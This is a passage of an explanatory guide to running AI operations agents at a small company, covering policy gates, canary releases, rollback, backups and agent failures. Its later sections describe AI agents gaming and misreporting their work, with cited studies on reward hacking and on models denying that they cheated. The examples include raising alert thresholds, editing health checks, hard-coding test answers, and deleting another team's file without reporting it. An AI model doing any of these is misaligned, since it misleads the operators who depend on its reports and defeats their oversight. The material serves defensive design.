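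Suppose the ticket company lets its agent clean up old test databases. Cloud databases often have a deletion protection setting, which the company turns on for the live database and leaves off for test copies. The company gives the agent permission A, to delete any database whose protection is off, and, for other reasons, permission B, to change database settings.

| Permissions | Can the agent delete the live database? |
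|---|---|
| A only | No, because its protection is on |
| B only | No, because B covers settings and not deletion |
| A and B | Yes, by switching off the protection and then deleting |

Two developers could each approve one of these permissions without noticing the problem. Testing might also miss it, because an agent with ten tools can make a million different sequences of six calls, and a tester would have to try one that uses these two permissions in the right order.

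A solver can work with the states that the sequences lead to instead of listing the sequences. Here a state depends only on whether the protection is on and whether the live database exists, so there are four possible states. The solver works out which of them the agent can reach with any number of calls. Once it shows that the agent can reach a state with no live database, the company can forbid the agent to change the protection setting.

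Other combinations of permissions can leak data. An agent might need permission to read customer records, so it can investigate failed payments, and permission to post updates on a public status page. With both, it could publish the records. A rule based on the agent's earlier actions could block it from posting externally once it has read confidential data.

### What the certainty covers

A proof is stronger than a test because it covers every scenario in the mathematical model at once. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's statement that automated reasoning proves or disproves statements with "100% certainty". Wheatley also reports AWS as saying that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any situation. This is misleading, because success in one scenario proves nothing about the others.

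*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that a checked software proof covers only its own model of the system and its specification. If the model differs from the real system, or the specification differs from what the company wants, the agent can still do damage even though the proof is valid.

Errors can arise when a language model translates the founder's English into a rule. For example, the founder might write that the agent may restart checkout if there is an incident and no sale is on, but the model might write "or" instead of "and".

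| Incident? | Sale on? | What she meant | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | Deny | Allow |
| No | No | Deny | Allow |
| No | Yes | Deny | Deny |

The analysis can miss the faulty rule because the rule is sometimes true and sometimes false, and needn't conflict with any other rule. As Dickson put it, mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Greenlight lets a team preview which scenarios and past calls a proposed rule would block. This helps catch rules that are too strict, but the faulty rule is too loose, so the founder would have to look for calls it wrongly allows.

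Some intentions are too vague to translate into rules that software can enforce. Nobody can verify a property without first stating it, a point Wayne (2026) makes about a different verification tool in *What TLA+ can and can't check* but which applies here too. For example, software can't enforce "Don't restart anything at a busy time" until someone defines "busy" as a number of requests per second. Dickson notes that many companies' real rules are in the heads of long-serving employees or in exceptions nobody wrote down, and a startup's rules are unlikely to be better documented.

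Tools can also report falsely. According to Dickson, AWS's documentation states that the analysis assumes a tool did what it reported. At the ticket company, the backup tool might report success after saving an empty file, and the gate would then allow an approved schema change with no usable backup. A rule also doesn't cover different spellings of the same value, so a rule written for "production" wouldn't protect a server labeled "prod". Some checks are inconclusive, and a cautious company would treat those as failures.

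The gate checks only the calls that pass through it. Greenlight's permission analysis covers the gateway the customer names but doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway with a token it had found, so a gateway elsewhere wouldn't have stopped it. A founder who runs a coding agent on a laptop that stores her own cloud login has the same problem. She would need to move the agent to an isolated machine, remove every other credential and block network connections that bypass the gate. Those steps rely on ordinary access settings and would help even without formal proof.

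There is little evidence yet of how well Greenlight works in practice. The service is in preview, and the early customers Pogorelec names mostly describe what they plan to do with it. Bellamkonda points out that AWS hasn't published terms for exporting the rules, so a startup might have to rewrite them if it changed supplier.

The cost is unclear too. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), AWS's pitch to startups, promises full coverage for a fraction of the cost of manual checking. AWS also says developers need no expertise in automated reasoning. But at the launch, its chief executive, Matt Garman, told consulting and resale partners that customers "need your help" to implement the new tools. A five-person company would probably do the work itself, and most of the effort would go into deciding what the rules should be.

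A gate doesn't make the agent better at its job either. Mzekandaba reports that when Garman introduced Greenlight, he argued that small errors add up over a thousand loops. Blocking a forbidden call limits the damage from an error but doesn't replace it with the right call. The rules also can't yet require an agent to do something, such as wake the founder when a repair fails. InfoQ reports that AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen.

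Even a correct gate that checks every call will let through mistakes that the policy permits. On the Friday of the ticket sale, the latest release was the harmless seat map. The sample policy would let the agent remove the seat map immediately, but would require the founder's approval to undo the 14:00 release that caused the fault.

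## How are bad changes caught and reversed, and which cannot be?

A harmful change that breaks no rule will pass a policy gate and reach production. The damage then depends on how many customers receive the change before anyone notices, and on whether the company can reverse it. Most methods for limiting the damage are older than AI agents and run on ordinary software, so they work whether a person or an agent made the change.

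Catching and reversing bad changes could help with a large share of incidents. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that bad releases once triggered well over 75% of outages at CloudKitchens, whose software processes food orders. Tian and colleagues cite a study that attributes 39.5% of high-severity incidents at a large cloud service to code and configuration bugs. The first figure covers triggers and the second covers underlying causes, which can differ because a release can trigger an outage whose underlying cause lies elsewhere.

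### Releasing to a few customers first

A canary release sends a new version to a small share of traffic before everyone gets it. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground as a warning of gas. At CloudKitchens, a release goes through four steps:

1. The release tool starts an extra copy of the service with the new code (the canary) and another with the old code (the baseline).
2. Both copies take live traffic alongside the existing ones.
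3. The tool compares their errors, delays and memory use. It uses a fresh baseline because a program that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for days.
4. If a check fails, the tool quickly goes back to the old version. If nothing fails over a longer period, it moves every copy to the new one.

Monitoring has to report each version separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of its requests. The service as a whole then fails only 1% of requests, which is easy to mistake for noise.

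Comparing the canary with the old version can also miss problems that affect both. *Canary analysis* (2018), which describes Google's tool for these comparisons, explains that the tool tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the old version, not whether it is healthy. If the new version overloads a database that both versions share, both slow down and the canary passes. Google therefore advises checking the service against its SLO as well.

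CloudKitchens reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The exact number is uncertain because the company labels some releases by hand and uses a language model to classify the rest. But canaries need traffic to work, and most startups have far less of it than CloudKitchens.

### How long a small company has to wait

Suppose a fault breaks 1% of requests at random. The chance that *n* requests in a row all succeed is 0.99^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

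*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 requests

The ticket company's refund service runs on two copies and gets 200 requests an hour. Adding a canary and a baseline makes four copies, so the canary gets a quarter of the traffic, or 50 requests an hour. It needs six hours to reach 299 requests.

| Share of requests the fault breaks | Requests for a 95% chance of one failure | Time at 50 an hour |
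|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 17 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 hours |

Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* describes release pipelines that can wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100, before continuing. A fault that affects 1% of requests would show up in a sample of 100 only 63% of the time. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* acknowledges this limit and describes the canary as a screen for severe problems, such as a fivefold rise in crashes.

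A single failed request doesn't prove that a release is bad. If the healthy version fails one request in a thousand, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 requests, so a tool that rolled back at the first failure would reject about a quarter of good releases. Requiring two failures cuts false alarms over 300 requests to about 4%, but the tool then needs 473 requests, or nine and a half hours, for a 95% chance of catching a fault that makes 1% of requests fail. Over 473 requests, the false alarm rate rises to about 8%.

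Dauginis and Chen found that Fisher's exact test, a statistical test suited to small samples, gave them useful answers sooner. It measures how surprising the split of failures would be if both versions were equally good. Say the canary and the baseline each handle 50 requests and five fail, all in the canary. The probability of that happening by chance is:

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 2.8%

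With four failures it would be 5.9%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The test uses the data well, but it can't make up for having too few requests.

The delay also limits how often a company can release. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries confuse the results. If each canary takes six hours, the refund service can have at most four releases a day, even if an agent could write forty. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want automated checks that evaluate a release at machine speed, but faster analysis would not shorten the wait for enough refund requests to analyze.

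### What to do with little traffic

Giving the canary half the traffic would shorten the wait to three hours. For mild faults, this would add little risk, because the tool needs 299 requests whatever the canary's share, and about three of them fail either way.

A small canary prevents more failures when the delay before reversal is fixed. If the company takes ten minutes to reverse a release that breaks everything, the refund service fails about 33 requests in a full release and eight in a 25% canary. A startup could therefore run short canaries to catch severe faults and rely on quick reversal for the rest.

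It can also generate artificial traffic, for example with a script that sends a thousand refund requests to a test copy in a few minutes. Google warns that such traffic runs a lot of code but rarely reproduces the variety of real customers' accounts and histories. On a billing system, it might also charge real cards, so the script should use the payment company's test mode if there is one.

Another method, called teeing, copies live requests to the new version and discards its replies, so customers never see them. The new version receives all 200 requests an hour, which cuts the wait to an hour and a half. Teeing suits pages that only display information. A copied refund request could pay the customer twice unless the company disconnects the new version from the payment system.

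A canary test can also miss a fault because of when it runs. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. The change that cut the ticket company's connection pool to five went out at 14:00, when five connections were plenty. A canary test that afternoon would have missed the problem, however many requests it included. Only a load test at the level of the last big sale would have caught it.

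### Letting software roll back by itself

An automatic rollback needs a measurement, a threshold and an earlier version to return to, but not an AI model. For the ticket company, the rule might be to restore the previous version if the canary fails at least five more requests than the baseline.

When a problem appears after a release, AWS recommends rolling back to protect customers, even before anyone knows whether the release caused it. This reduces the need for a quick diagnosis, which many agents struggle with. If the release was not the cause, the rollback has delayed a new feature by a few hours.

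False alarms can undermine automatic rollback. CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable measurements caused so many needless rollbacks that its engineers became frustrated. Now critical checks trigger an immediate rollback, warnings go to an engineer, and experimental checks are only recorded. A company with nobody on call has no one to review warnings at night, so it has to either roll back on every warning, which would undo some good releases, or ignore them.

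A badly chosen time window also causes false alarms. Google gives the example of a tool that evaluates a 30-minute canary by errors per hour. That figure includes errors from before the canary started, so an unrelated problem can make the tool reject a good release.

Some bad releases look better than the version they replace. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a new version, running as a canary, changed the format of shared data. Only the canary could read the new format, so it had fewer errors than the old copies it was breaking. CloudKitchens now also tracks whole operations across services. The ticket company could do the equivalent by counting completed purchases, which would fall whichever program was failing.

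Automatic rollback works best when a fault appears soon after the release that caused it. An agent that can investigate is more useful for delayed faults, such as the one in the ticket company's connection pool.

### Blue-green deployment and feature flags

Rolling back can be slow if the company has to start the old version again. Blue-green deployment avoids this by keeping two complete copies of the system. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* describes the sequence:

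1. The blue copy serves customers with the current version.
2. The company installs the new version on the green copy.
3. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, moves traffic from blue to green.
4. Blue keeps running for a set period. If something goes wrong, one action sends the traffic back.
5. When the period ends without trouble, the company shuts blue down.

Google uses the colours the other way round, with green serving customers and blue waiting. Runbooks and instructions to agents should therefore say "old version" and "new version", because "send traffic to blue" could mean either.

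Blue-green deployment needs twice the usual resources while the old and new versions run side by side. If all traffic moves at once, the company has to compare the service before and after the switch, which Google considers risky. After a Monday morning release, for example, it would be comparing weekday customers with weekend ones. If traffic moves gradually, the deployment becomes a canary release. Both versions normally share one database, so switching back doesn't undo anything the new version wrote there.

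A feature flag can reverse a change to one part of a program just as quickly. The ticket company could release its seat map with the flag off, so customers would notice nothing, and then turn the map on for its own staff, for 5% of customers, and finally for everyone. If checkout slowed down, the founder or an agent could turn the map off without a rollback, as AWS explains.

A feature flag has to be in the code before trouble starts, and it controls only the code behind it. Old flags also accumulate, and each one doubles the number of possible combinations of settings. Ten on/off flags give 1,024 versions of the program, most of which nobody has tested.

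### When going back removes later fixes

Rolling back a bad change can also remove good changes released after it. This is called the Intervening Pull Request Problem, and it gets worse as changes are released more often. If the ticket company releases three changes a day and takes two days to notice a fault, a rollback would also remove six later changes. Google expects organisations to aim for about four times as much code with AI. If releases grew in proportion, the rollback would remove 24 later changes, some of which may be security patches.

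A team can remove only the faulty change and release the result as a new version, provided later changes don't depend on it. If the seat map had started to use a function from the faulty change, removing that function would break the map. A feature flag avoids this conflict because the code stays in place, so Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend relying heavily on flags.

They also want AI to speed up fixing forward, which keeps every later improvement. Fixing forward may be the only choice when the new version has already stored data that the old one can't read.

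Google's earlier chapter on canaries describes a team that cannot roll back and must find the defect, patch it and release again during the outage, which will almost certainly prolong the harm. AI can speed up writing the patch, but unlike a rollback, a patch depends on a correct diagnosis. The patch also needs its own canary, which could take longer than the repair on a service that receives 50 requests an hour.

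A sensible order for a small company would be to turn off the feature flag if there is one, roll back if the faulty release is the latest, and fix forward only when both would do more harm than the fault. Frequent small releases make rollback available more often, provided the company notices faults quickly.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

On November 18, 2025, many websites that route their traffic through Cloudflare showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC.

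Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt a file that helped Cloudflare's software tell people from bots, and Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network. After the permissions change, the query also returned duplicate entries from a second set of tables that it previously couldn't access. This increased the number of bot-detection features in the file from about 60 to more than 200. The traffic software accepted at most 200, so it crashed when it read the file.

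Errors began on Cloudflare's network at 11:28. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files, so the network recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. That pattern resembled an attack, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time. The team stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had sent a known good one everywhere by 14:30. The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover.

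The permissions change rolled out gradually, but this did not protect customers because the file it produced went everywhere at once. A company that wants gradual releases has to apply them at the point where a change reaches customers.

Cloudflare already released new software versions in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. A bad version could be reversed automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that configuration changes skipped these stages and spread within seconds. On December 5, before Cloudflare had fixed this, engineers hurrying to protect customers from a security flaw made another configuration change, which broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

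By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal configuration gradually and can reverse it automatically. If Cloudflare's software receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare believes the November file would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

Small companies can easily make the same mistake, because a setting, such as the ticket company's connection pool, looks less dangerous than code. Amazon puts settings and feature flags through pipelines with the same checks and automatic rollback as code (AWS, 2021). An agent that can change settings outside such a pipeline can cause a smaller outage like Cloudflare's.

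### Changing stored data in stages

Rolling back to old code is easy if the old code can still read the data. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs write data or communicate. If a new version compresses the data it stores, the old version can't read that data, and rolling back causes a second outage.

Amazon splits a change to a data format into two phases. In the prepare phase, it updates every server to read both formats but keep writing the old one. In the activate phase, servers start writing the new format. Amazon usually waits a few days between the phases and checks that every server has completed the first, because any server that missed it couldn't read the new data.

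The same idea works for changes to a database schema. Suppose the ticket company stores each seat as text such as "B12" and wants separate columns for the row and the number.

| Step | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add two empty columns | Remove them |
| 2 | Release code that writes both forms and reads the old one | Return to the previous code |
| 3 | Fill in the new columns for older orders and check them | Clear them and repeat |
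| 4 | Release code that reads the new columns and still writes both forms | Return to the code from step 2 |
| 5 | Release code that stops writing the old column | Return to the code from step 4, but no further |
| 6 | Delete the old column | Restore it from a backup |

After step 5, new orders have nothing in the old column, so if the company went back to the code from step 2, those customers would see no seat. An agent could write all six steps in minutes and might run them in an afternoon, but the company needs time between steps to find out whether it wants to go back.

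Amazon tests rollback before each release. In an environment that resembles production, it installs the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then reverses the process under simulated traffic. Amazon once missed a fault because each service in the test environment had only one server, so old and new versions never ran together. A startup with a single test server could miss the same kind of fault.

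### Getting lost data back

Staged changes don't help if an agent deletes the data. The company then needs backups, and before setting them up it should decide how much recent data it can accept losing, measured in time (the recovery point objective), and how long it can take to get the service back (the recovery time objective).

Suppose the ticket company backs up its database every night at 03:00, and an agent deletes the database at 18:10 on Friday, ten minutes into the sale. The company loses the 15 hours and 10 minutes of orders placed since the last backup. At 100 orders a minute, the sale alone would leave 1,000 customers who have paid but have no ticket on record.

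Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by keeping a full copy of the database plus a log of every later change. The company restores the copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the deletion. If the log reaches safe storage every five minutes, the company loses at most five minutes of orders, or 500 at that rate.

Larger databases take longer to restore. Copying 500 gigabytes back at 100 megabytes a second takes 83 minutes, nearly twice the ticket company's monthly error budget, before any replay or checking. A company that needs faster recovery can keep a second live database that continuously copies the first. This protects against a broken machine, but the second database will also copy a deletion within seconds, so it doesn't replace a backup.

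Restoring a whole database to an earlier moment can also destroy good data. If an agent corrupts ticket prices at 14:00 and somebody notices at 18:00, going back to 13:59 erases four hours of valid orders. It is usually better to restore the earlier data into a separate database, compare the two and replace only the damaged prices.

Backups should be in a separate cloud account that production credentials can't log in to. The production account should be able to add new copies but not delete or overwrite old ones. For a five-person company, this requires a second account, a storage rule that blocks early deletion, and a login that the founder doesn't keep on her laptop. This setup would have made the PocketOS deletion much less frightening, because Crane would have had a recent copy of his own.

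Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay has to include their working hours. If nobody checks the system over the weekend, a 48-hour delay that starts at 17:00 on Friday ends at 17:00 on Sunday, before anyone has looked. Seven days would be safer, with a message to every employee when the period starts. The delay usually covers only the deletion of a whole database or disk, so a command that empties the tables inside a database, as Prisma's did, takes effect immediately.

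None of this is reliable until someone has restored a backup. In a restore drill, the company loads the latest backup into an empty database, counts the orders, opens a few of them in the application and records how long the drill took. An agent with permission to read backups and create a temporary database could do this every month. A person should check the result occasionally, since the agent may misreport it.

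### An agent that undoes its own repairs

Stratus, the research agent that did best at repair in SREGym, applies the idea of rollback to the agent's own actions. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call its safety rule transactional no-regression. The rule relies on a severity score for the state *s* of the system:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

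The weights *w* are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. Stratus handles each repair as follows:

1. It records the state of the system.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands and stores each change on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest item first.
3. It calculates the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stays.
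4. If the score has risen, a separate undo agent works back through the stack and restores the recorded state. Stratus then tries another plan.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so the repair stays. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, which raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation returns it to 15.

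Severity, measured between repairs, can never exceed its starting value, because each repair either leaves the severity score no higher than before or returns the system to its earlier state.

It depends on three assumptions: only one agent may change the system at a time, each plan has a limited length, and undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the last assumption, Stratus refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo isn't practical for some things, including an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems.

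The proof also assumes that only the agent changes the system. In a real outage, rising traffic may increase severity while the agent is only reading logs. The guarantee also doesn't cover the repair period. When severity went from 15 to 30, customers had worse service until the undo finished. A slow memory leak would pass the check too, because the score still looks fine when the agent calculates it.

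Undo made a large difference in tests. With undo, Stratus repaired 9 of 13 problems using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without it, each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, and Stratus repaired 3. With a single attempt, it repaired 2. The sample is small, but the gap is consistent with failed repairs making later ones harder.

But the full system was slower, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with 73 seconds for a single attempt. An 812-second outage would use nearly a third of the ticket company's monthly error budget. On ITBench, Stratus repaired 9 of 18 problems, but eight of those repairs were restarts, which that benchmark's lenient check accepts.

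### What no rollback can reach

Undoing an action also requires knowing whether it happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in the middle of a task, describes a payment that goes through, but the reply is lost and the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may have paid for nothing. The usual protection is to attach a unique code to each payment, so that the payment company recognises a second attempt and doesn't charge again.

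Actions fall into three classes. The company can restore the earlier state after a reversible action. It can't do so after a compensable action, but it can make up for most of the harm. An irreversible action has effects that no later action can fully undo.

| Action | Class | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release code that leaves stored data alone | Reversible | Return to the old version |
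| Change a setting or a feature flag | Reversible | Restore the old value |
| Delete a database that has delayed deletion | Reversible until the delay ends | Cancel the deletion |
| Charge a customer twice | Compensable | Refund the money, perhaps days later |
| Email the wrong starting time for a concert | Compensable | Send a correction, which some people will miss |
| Sell one seat to two people | Compensable | Offer one of them another seat or a refund |
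| Email one customer's details to another | Irreversible | Tell the people affected |
| Publish a password or token | Irreversible | Replace it and find out who used it |
| Lose orders that no other system recorded | Irreversible | Ask customers for their receipts |

The same tool can appear in more than one class. Sending an email is compensable or irreversible depending on what the email contains, so a rule based only on the tool's name can't classify it reliably. Replacing a leaked token stops further use of it but doesn't take back data that someone has already copied.

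Recovering lost orders depends on what records other companies hold. PocketOS could rebuild many bookings from payment records and confirmation emails. It would have had no records to work from if customers had booked without paying or receiving an email.

Even a perfect rollback helps only later customers. If a ticket site's checkout fails for ten minutes and a concert sells out in that time, the people who saw an error can no longer buy tickets.

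A company can make some actions easier to undo before it lets an agent perform them. It can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it only once the ticket exists, so that a failed order needs no refund. It can hold bulk emails in a queue for ten minutes, which leaves time to cancel a message that gives 5,000 ticket holders the wrong date. Password reset emails can't wait that long, so they would need a separate queue.

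## What if the AI operator fails or misreports?

An operations agent can fail like any other software, and so can the outside companies it depends on. It may stop working during an incident, or keep working and report a repair it never made. A timer can detect an agent that has gone silent, but a false report is harder to catch because it looks like a report of a real repair.

### When the model provider has an outage

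Most agents rely on a model that runs on another company's computers. On August 24, 2026, requests to Claude models failed unusually often for nearly three hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic posted another notice with the same title for September 22, and *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) for September 29. The independent tracker IsAIDownNow quotes OpenAI's official updates in *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) and on its page for 4 December.

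| Date in 2026 | What had raised error rates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| August 24 | Several Claude models | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| September 22 | Several Claude models | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| September 29 | Claude's apps, Claude Code and some API requests | About an hour for most services |
| November 19 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | 56 minutes |
| December 4–5 | OpenAI's Agents API | 1 hour 43 minutes until OpenAI reported it was only monitoring |

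Some requests still succeeded, so an agent that kept retrying might still have worked, though slowly. The three Anthropic incidents add up to about 305 minutes, or 0.35% of August and September. There were other incidents, so suppose the model is unavailable 1% of the time. If the ticket company has two incidents a month, unrelated to the provider's outages, one would begin during an outage about every four years, which is a risk a startup could accept.

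Switching to another model from the same provider may not help. Five Claude models had errors at the same time on October 25, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic* (2026). On November 9, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) listed 14 affected components, including the agent service and login. During the September 29 incident, many people couldn't sign in to Claude or start a Claude Code session, and Anthropic asked those already signed in not to sign out.

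A second provider avoids that problem, but the replacement model needs its own credentials and tests. Models differed widely in Incident-Arena, so an untested backup could be much worse than the agent it replaces.

### How AWS's automation broke and people repaired it

The AWS outage of October 19–20, 2025 involved no AI agent. It began in the automation that manages DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, for Amazon's DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong:

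1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and DynamoDB's main address pointed to no machines at all.

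The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the DNS records by hand after 2 hours 37 minutes.

Other services took until the following afternoon to recover, partly because more automation went wrong. Health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them as failed and took working capacity out of service, so engineers had to switch off the automatic failover. Amazon's data warehouse service, Redshift, tried to replace machines when no new ones could start, and some customers' systems stayed unavailable into the next day. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers became so overloaded that it couldn't catch up. Engineers had no recovery procedure for that and tried several remedies before one worked.

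Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) asked what would happen if AI agents amplified problems in the same way. Agents are exposed to the same timing fault, because an agent may read a setting, investigate for four minutes and then change a system that has since been altered. A gate can prevent this by giving each setting a version number and rejecting any change based on an old version. But AWS also had an automatic check, and it failed in circumstances its designers hadn't foreseen. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. This was possible only because its engineers could do the work without the automation.

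### When the agent and the service share a cloud

The estimate of one overlap every four years assumes that the agent and the service fail independently, but they don't if both run on the same cloud. During the October outage, customers had trouble signing in to AWS's console until 1:25 a.m. and couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m. The service that issues temporary credentials also had errors for about an hour and a half. An agent that requests fresh credentials for every repair, which is otherwise good practice, might not have received any.

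Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, reports that customers' repair tools were unreachable or showed stale data, and that written procedures for switching to another system relied on AWS interfaces that were down.

Existing virtual machines kept running throughout the AWS outage, but new ones couldn't start for hours. An agent could have made matters worse by shutting down a slow server to replace it. An agent running on a different cloud couldn't have repaired AWS, but it could still have told the founder what had happened and put up a page saying sales had paused.

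### Updates, runaway loops and competing agents

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even when the company hasn't changed its own files. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. The ticket company could lock the model version where its supplier allows this, save ten past incidents as tests, and limit each new version to giving advice for its first few weeks. Ten tests would reveal a large drop in quality but not a small one.

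Loops can be expensive as well as harmful. Suppose an alert switches on and off every two minutes from 18:00 on Friday until 09:00 on Monday, and each time starts a new investigation costing $2, about the average for Claude Opus 5.5 in Incident-Arena. The 1,890 investigations would cost $3,780, not counting any servers the agent adds. Rate limits, circuit breakers and spending caps can stop such a loop.

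The cap has to refuse further requests, not just trigger a warning email, because nobody may read the email before Monday. Watching the provider's usage page isn't enough either, because the page can fail. OpenAI's stopped working properly for 46 minutes on December 1, according to IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 1 December 2026* (2026). A cap for each incident, such as $20, is better than a monthly cap, which a false alarm could use up before a real incident. Cloud spending needs a separate limit on new servers, since a cap that shut down existing ones would cause an outage.

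Two agents can also undo each other's work. If one removes idle servers to save money and another adds servers when checkout slows down, they could alternate all night, even though each step is reasonable on its own. The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change a given setting.

Agents that share notes can pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could pass an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. An operations agent may likewise silence an alert instead of fixing the problem if the shared notes show that another agent did so. The company should therefore reject the false repair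 and remove it from the notes.

### Clearing the alert without fixing the fault

In this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. At the ticket company, an agent told to clear a slow-checkout alert could raise the threshold from two seconds to twenty, change the health check to load the home page instead of the checkout, or restart the program and declare success while the queue builds up again. In each case the dashboard would look healthy, but customers still couldn't buy tickets.

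Some false reports, perhaps including those from Replit's agent and in Incident-Arena, are honest mistakes, but they misinform the founder just as badly as deliberate ones. Asking the agent won't reliably reveal whether a false report was honest. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

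Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions, 87 faked measurements, and 45 tampering with tests. We can't infer from these counts that destruction is more common, because a user soon notices a missing database but may never notice a weakened test.

The best comparison between current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

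| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

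In one scenario that closely resembles operations work, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary and keeps them private so they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't count how many are this close to operations work. The tests also don't measure whether an agent can repair a live service.

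If the ticket company's 24 incidents a year gave an agent chances to cheat as often as these scenarios do, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every five years, Opus 5.5 once a year and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15 times a year. Real incidents may offer fewer chances, so the figures are more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how many false reports a company will get.

### Checks that the agent can't edit

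An outside uptime check runs on another company's computers and tests the service by using it as a customer would. For the ticket company, it could buy a test ticket every minute and confirm that the order exists. The agent should not be able to log in to the monitoring account or change who gets the alarm. The check should vary the event and the seat, because an agent could hard-code a response to a purchase that never changes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work.

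A heartbeat alarm can detect that the agent has stopped working even when the service is healthy, which an uptime check can't do. The agent's program sends a signal every five minutes to an outside service, which raises an alarm if it receives nothing for fifteen minutes. The signal alone shows only that the program is running, and it would continue during an outage at the model provider. Once an hour, the agent should therefore also have to answer a small question that requires the model, such as which of two sample logs contains an error. Someone should stop the signal on purpose every month to check that the alarm still goes off.

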